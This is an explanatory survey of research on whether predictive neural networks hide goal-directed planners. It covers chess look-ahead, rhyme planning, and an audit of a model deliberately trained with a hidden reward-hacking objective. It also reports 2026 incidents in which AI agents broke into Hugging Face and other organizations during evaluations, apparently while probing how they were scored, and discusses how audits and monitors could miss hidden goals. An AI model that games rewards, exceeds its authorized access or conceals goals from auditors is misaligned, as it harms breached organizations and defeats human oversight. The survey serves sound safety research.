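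The main objections to the civilisation scenario also don't apply to the manipulative author. The author can publish on a website, so it needs no output channel in another universe. A rough guess at what the author would write may be enough to mislead someone, so the model doesn't have to run billions of years of history within a forward pass. However, the author can be no more persuasive than the model's guess.

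Whether a model is open to anthropic capture depends on what it has learned to predict. If it predicts the text that people on Earth collect, a distant simulator is irrelevant. *Conditioning Predictive Models* suggests that a model could instead learn to predict any stream of data that resembles its training text. Such a model might treat a simulator's copy of its inputs as another possible source of that data, which would leave it vulnerable.

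## What experiments on trained networks show

If the street camera's network contained a planner with the goal of an empty street, researchers could look for three signs. The network would search through possible outputs or plans. It would keep the same goal when forecasting a car park or a railway station. Its forecasts would also be less accurate where errors helped to empty the street.

No single sign would be enough to show that a predictor contains a goal-directed agent, because direct predictors can also search, have fixed habits and make mistakes. Researchers have good evidence of internal look-ahead, some of it in networks trained only to predict. The clearest persistent goal they have studied is one they put into a network themselves. No published experiment appears to have found that a network trained only to predict distorts its forecasts to serve a goal.

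### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that combines a neural network with a conventional search through possible moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the network without the search. The network has 109 million parameters and chooses each move in a single forward pass, yet its rating on the website Lichess is over 2600.

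To find out whether the network looks ahead, the researchers collected about 22,500 puzzles that it solved but a weaker version did not. In many of these, the player gives up a piece, the opponent takes it, and the player's next move, the third in the sequence, is decisive.

The network keeps separate internal values, called activations, for each of the 64 squares. The researchers ran it on a puzzle and on a slightly altered board, then copied one square's activations from the altered run into the original one, a technique called activation patching. When they patched the square where the third move would land, the average effect was large enough to cut the probability of the correct first move from 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Patching the most influential of the other squares, apart from the first move's destination and the altered square, would cut it only to about 37 per cent.

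The researchers also trained a probe, a simple classifier, to identify the third move's destination from the network's activations. It was correct 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent when they used a network with random parameters.

Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play in each puzzle, so they did not show that the network compares alternatives. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found some evidence that it does. Altering the squares that mattered to one line of play often made the network switch to another. Cruz also found traces of moves as far ahead as the seventh, although the probe detected the seventh only weakly.

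This network was trained only to predict the output of a planner. Its training data came from searches run by an earlier version of Leela, and its main task was to match how often the search had explored each move. The result therefore supports the idea that predicting planners takes some planning machinery, but it doesn't show that the network uses this machinery for anything else. Chess also makes it hard to separate prediction from other uses, because the most accurate prediction of a strong player's move is usually a good move.

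### When look-ahead does not decide the output

The same network sometimes finds the right move and then outputs a different one. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) converted the activations after each layer into a choice of move. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer gave the solution but the final output was a different move. Look-ahead was working normally in these positions, since the network still represented the later moves of the winning line and those moves still affected its output.

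About 87 per cent of these puzzles involved a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced the winning move with a quieter one. Its later layers gave more weight to safety. When the researchers adjusted the activations to counter this preference, the network solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles it had got wrong.

The preference for safety made the network worse at its training task, because the search it was trained to match would have put almost all its weight on the winning move. The preference is more likely a habit than a distortion of the network's predictions to serve a goal, such as protecting the king. Quiet moves are sensible in most training positions, and the network also plays them in rare positions where they are wrong.

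A network can therefore show a consistent preference and lose accuracy without having a plan. To show that a goal caused the errors, researchers would need evidence that the errors depend on their effects. For example, the planner in the street camera's network should predict heavy traffic if that prediction sends cars elsewhere, but light traffic if the owners respond to predictions of heavy traffic by widening the road.

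### Planning a rhyme

Evidence of planning in language models comes mostly from short poems. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. They built an approximate copy of it from 30 million features, components that each tend to respond to one recognizable concept.

Researchers gave a language model the first line of a poem, ending in "grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line ending in "powerful habit". They could also make it end the line with "green", which doesn't rhyme, but only by intervening at the line break.

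Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. They say their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the published cases are ones where it worked. The model they studied, Haiku, had also been post-trained, so the result can't show what pretraining alone produces.

Later studies disagree about how common such planning is. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the same first line to Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller Google model. Gemma ended its line with "crunchy habit", but the features for "habit" affected the output only when the model reached that word, so it seems to have improvised the rhyme.

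The same model did plan on some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which in Python means writing code that contains the number 1. A feature for that 1 was active several tokens before the model wrote it, and helped the model choose a comma instead of a closing bracket. With the feature suppressed, the model closed the bracket and the program failed its test.

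Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, say a model is planning only if it meets two requirements. It must represent a later word in a way that causes it to write that word, and the representation must also make it choose earlier words that prepare for the later one. They tested models from Alibaba's Qwen-3 family on 985 opening lines. When they altered the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the 14-billion-parameter model produced the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. But the lines it wrote after the change prepared for the new rhyme no better than the original lines had, so it did not meet the second requirement.

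In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) also found planning. They tested 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, and changed each model's activations at a single token to push it towards another rhyme. In one case, a line about soaring above "where true joy will sing" became one about soaring "bathed in a golden light".

Maar and colleagues tested whether the earlier words in a couplet's second line set up its rhyme. They removed the first line and the last word of the second, then asked each model to supply the missing word. Every model chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the rest of the second line had made that rhyme more likely.

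Part of the disagreement may come from where researchers intervene. In most models, Maar and colleagues could change the rhyme by intervening at the last word of the first line. That word determines the rhyme, so a model might use it only when producing the rhyming word. A representation at the line break is better evidence that the model has prepared for the rhyme.

Ma and Rui (2026) compared the two positions in *Where's the Plan?*. In the largest models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, a probe could read the coming rhyme from the line break. But patching the line break changed the rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B, up to 63 per cent of the time. It had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B. The 63 per cent figure comes from only five pairs of prompts and has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 48 to 78 per cent.

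A network can therefore contain information about its future output without using it. Hanna and Ameisen found the same with stories. In some models, a probe could often predict from the activations which animal the next sentence would introduce. Yet when they replaced those activations with ones from a story about a different animal, the model switched to that animal less than 10 per cent of the time.

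### Planning in networks trained only to predict

Several of these studies also tested models before post-training, and found planning there too.

| Test | Pretrained model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Programming, Gemma-2-2B | Plans, but often less successfully | Plans more successfully |
| Choosing "a" or "an", Qwen-3 | Slightly better at "an" in most sizes | Slightly worse |
| Choosing "is" or "are" after a sum, Qwen-3 | Poor at "is" in every size | Good at "is" in the largest models |
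| Rhymes, several families | Plans, usually more weakly | Usually plans more strongly |

(The pretraining data of recent models often include text written by other models that have had post-training, so "trained only to predict" doesn't mean that the model has learned only from people.)

Post-training doesn't seem to create this kind of planning from nothing. Nor does the planning require a goal beyond accurate prediction. In one of Hanna and Ameisen's examples, the model has to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". If the next word is an article and a noun follows it directly, then

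P("an") = Σ P(noun), summed over nouns that begin with a vowel sound

Suppose the model predicts that the next noun will be "accountant" with a probability of 70 per cent, "auditor" with 5 per cent and "bookkeeper" with 25 per cent. It should then give "an" a probability of 75 per cent. A model that didn't predict the noun in advance could rely only on "a" being more common in English, so its loss would be higher. Qwen-3 models with fewer than 2 billion parameters always chose "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in over 80 per cent of the cases that needed it.

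The planned word also depends entirely on the prompt. Given a different first line, Haiku would plan a different rhyme, so "rabbit" isn't a goal the model keeps across contexts. This planning could be part of a planner with its own goal, but a model also needs it to predict poems well.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that pretraining may do little to encourage planning. If a model wrongly predicts "a", the training text still supplies "an", and the model continues from there. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own output and has to continue from its mistakes, so this training may encourage planning more. They did not test this hypothesis.

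### A goal that researchers planted

The most direct study of a persistent goal dates from 2025, when researchers at Anthropic trained a language model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it. They first trained the model on text about supposed errors in reward models, the networks that score a model's answers during post-training. They then trained it to exploit some of these errors. One supposed error was giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so the model added chocolate to dishes where it didn't belong.

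The model also exploited errors that this training had never rewarded. This is better evidence of a goal than a fixed list of habits would be, because the model seemed to combine an aim, getting high scores from reward models, with what it had learned about how they score responses. The aim also appeared in many kinds of task.

The teams knew neither the objective nor how the researchers had trained the model. Three of the four teams had access to the model's parameters and training data, and all three found the objective by examining the model's internal features, trying unusual prompts and searching the training data. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and did not find the objective.

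The study shows that a language model can have such an objective and that auditors with enough access can sometimes detect it. It can't show that such an objective would arise on its own, because the researchers chose the objective and trained it into the model.

The auditors' success may not carry over to unplanned goals either. The training data contained text that described the supposed errors, and finding it gave a team a strong clue. If a goal arose by itself, the data might contain no comparable clue.

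The objective also concerned the model's own answers. An audit of a predictor would have to check how it predicts other people's text, for example by testing whether it predicts too much chocolate in a human cook's recipes.

### Forecasts from pretrained models

Such a test needs a model without post-training and a case where the accurate forecast is known. The coin-toss experiment by Marks and colleagues comes closest. In that experiment, the distortion appeared only after post-training. But the experiment covers one kind of forecast from one pretrained model, so it is weak evidence about other goals and other models.

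*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) varied how much text about AI the pretraining data contained and measured how often the models chose misaligned answers to multiple-choice questions. With one standard prompt, models trained on unfiltered data chose them 29 per cent of the time, and models trained on filtered data 25 per cent. Adding artificial text about misaligned AI in a later stage of training raised the rate to 38 per cent, while adding such text throughout pretraining lowered the rate to 19 per cent.

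Pretraining can therefore affect how a model later behaves. But the researchers took these measurements after post-training, and a multiple-choice answer may reveal only which character the model is portraying. The experiment did not test whether any model made its predictions less accurate to achieve a goal.

A thorough search for distorted forecasts of ordinary text would be difficult because nobody knows the true probability of the next word. Researchers would have to compare many forecasts with what came next. When the probability is near 50 per cent, detecting a bias of one percentage point takes about 10,000 independent cases, which give a standard error of half a point. Researchers would also need some idea of the goal to know which forecasts it would raise and which it would lower.

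### The unauthorized actions of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Anthropic also disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during evaluations. These actions were goal-directed and had real effects, so they might seem to be the missing evidence.

These cases are weak evidence about predictors because developers had trained the systems on their behaviour as well as on prediction, and the behavioural training alone could have produced the goals. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation scored them. Training on scored tasks explains that motive at least as well as a goal left over from pretraining does.

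The incidents should only slightly change anyone's estimate of the probability that pretraining sometimes creates hidden goals. To use invented figures, suppose that incidents like these had a 50 per cent chance of happening if pretraining never creates hidden goals, and a 60 per cent chance if it sometimes does. Someone whose estimate was 1 per cent should then raise it to about 1.2 per cent.

Testing the pretrained versions of these models in the same situation would be more informative but still not conclusive, because a pretrained model that continued the record of a reckless agent might only be predicting what such an agent would do. The incidents matter a great deal for the safety of AI agents, but they don't show that a predictor distorted its forecasts to serve a goal.

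### What current tools could miss

A goal might affect the output only in rare circumstances. If it does so on one prompt in a million, a test with 100,000 random prompts has only about a 10 per cent chance of including one of them. Raising that chance to 95 per cent takes about 3 million prompts, and researchers would still have to distinguish the result from an ordinary error. Random prompts won't reveal the goal if its effect depends on something absent from the tests, such as evidence that the forecasts now control traffic lights.

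Methods that look inside the network have a similar problem. Lindsey and colleagues trace which features contributed to a particular output, so a feature that is inactive on that prompt doesn't appear in the result. Their copy of the model also includes error terms that nobody can interpret, and it reuses the model's attention patterns, which control how information moves between tokens, without explaining them.

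Rhymes are also easier to study because researchers can list the likely words in advance and check whether an intervention changes the one the model writes. A hidden goal may never lead the model to write a single word that reveals it. Hanna and Ameisen note that there has been little work on tracing such goals, although they think researchers could work backwards from a broader action, such as making a particular suggestion.

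Researchers have detected scheming in some models by reading their written reasoning, but a model may also reason within a forward pass without writing anything down.

A search that tests one component at a time can miss a mechanism even when researchers know it exists. Ma and Rui tried to find which attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, carried the rhyme to the line break in Gemma-3-27B. Replacing the output of any single head had no measurable effect, but replacing five together changed the rhyme 46 per cent of the time. That was almost three-quarters of the effect of replacing all the activations at that position in the layer where that worked best. They already knew which rhyme to expect and where in the text to look, and they chose which heads to test by how much each attended to the rhyming word.
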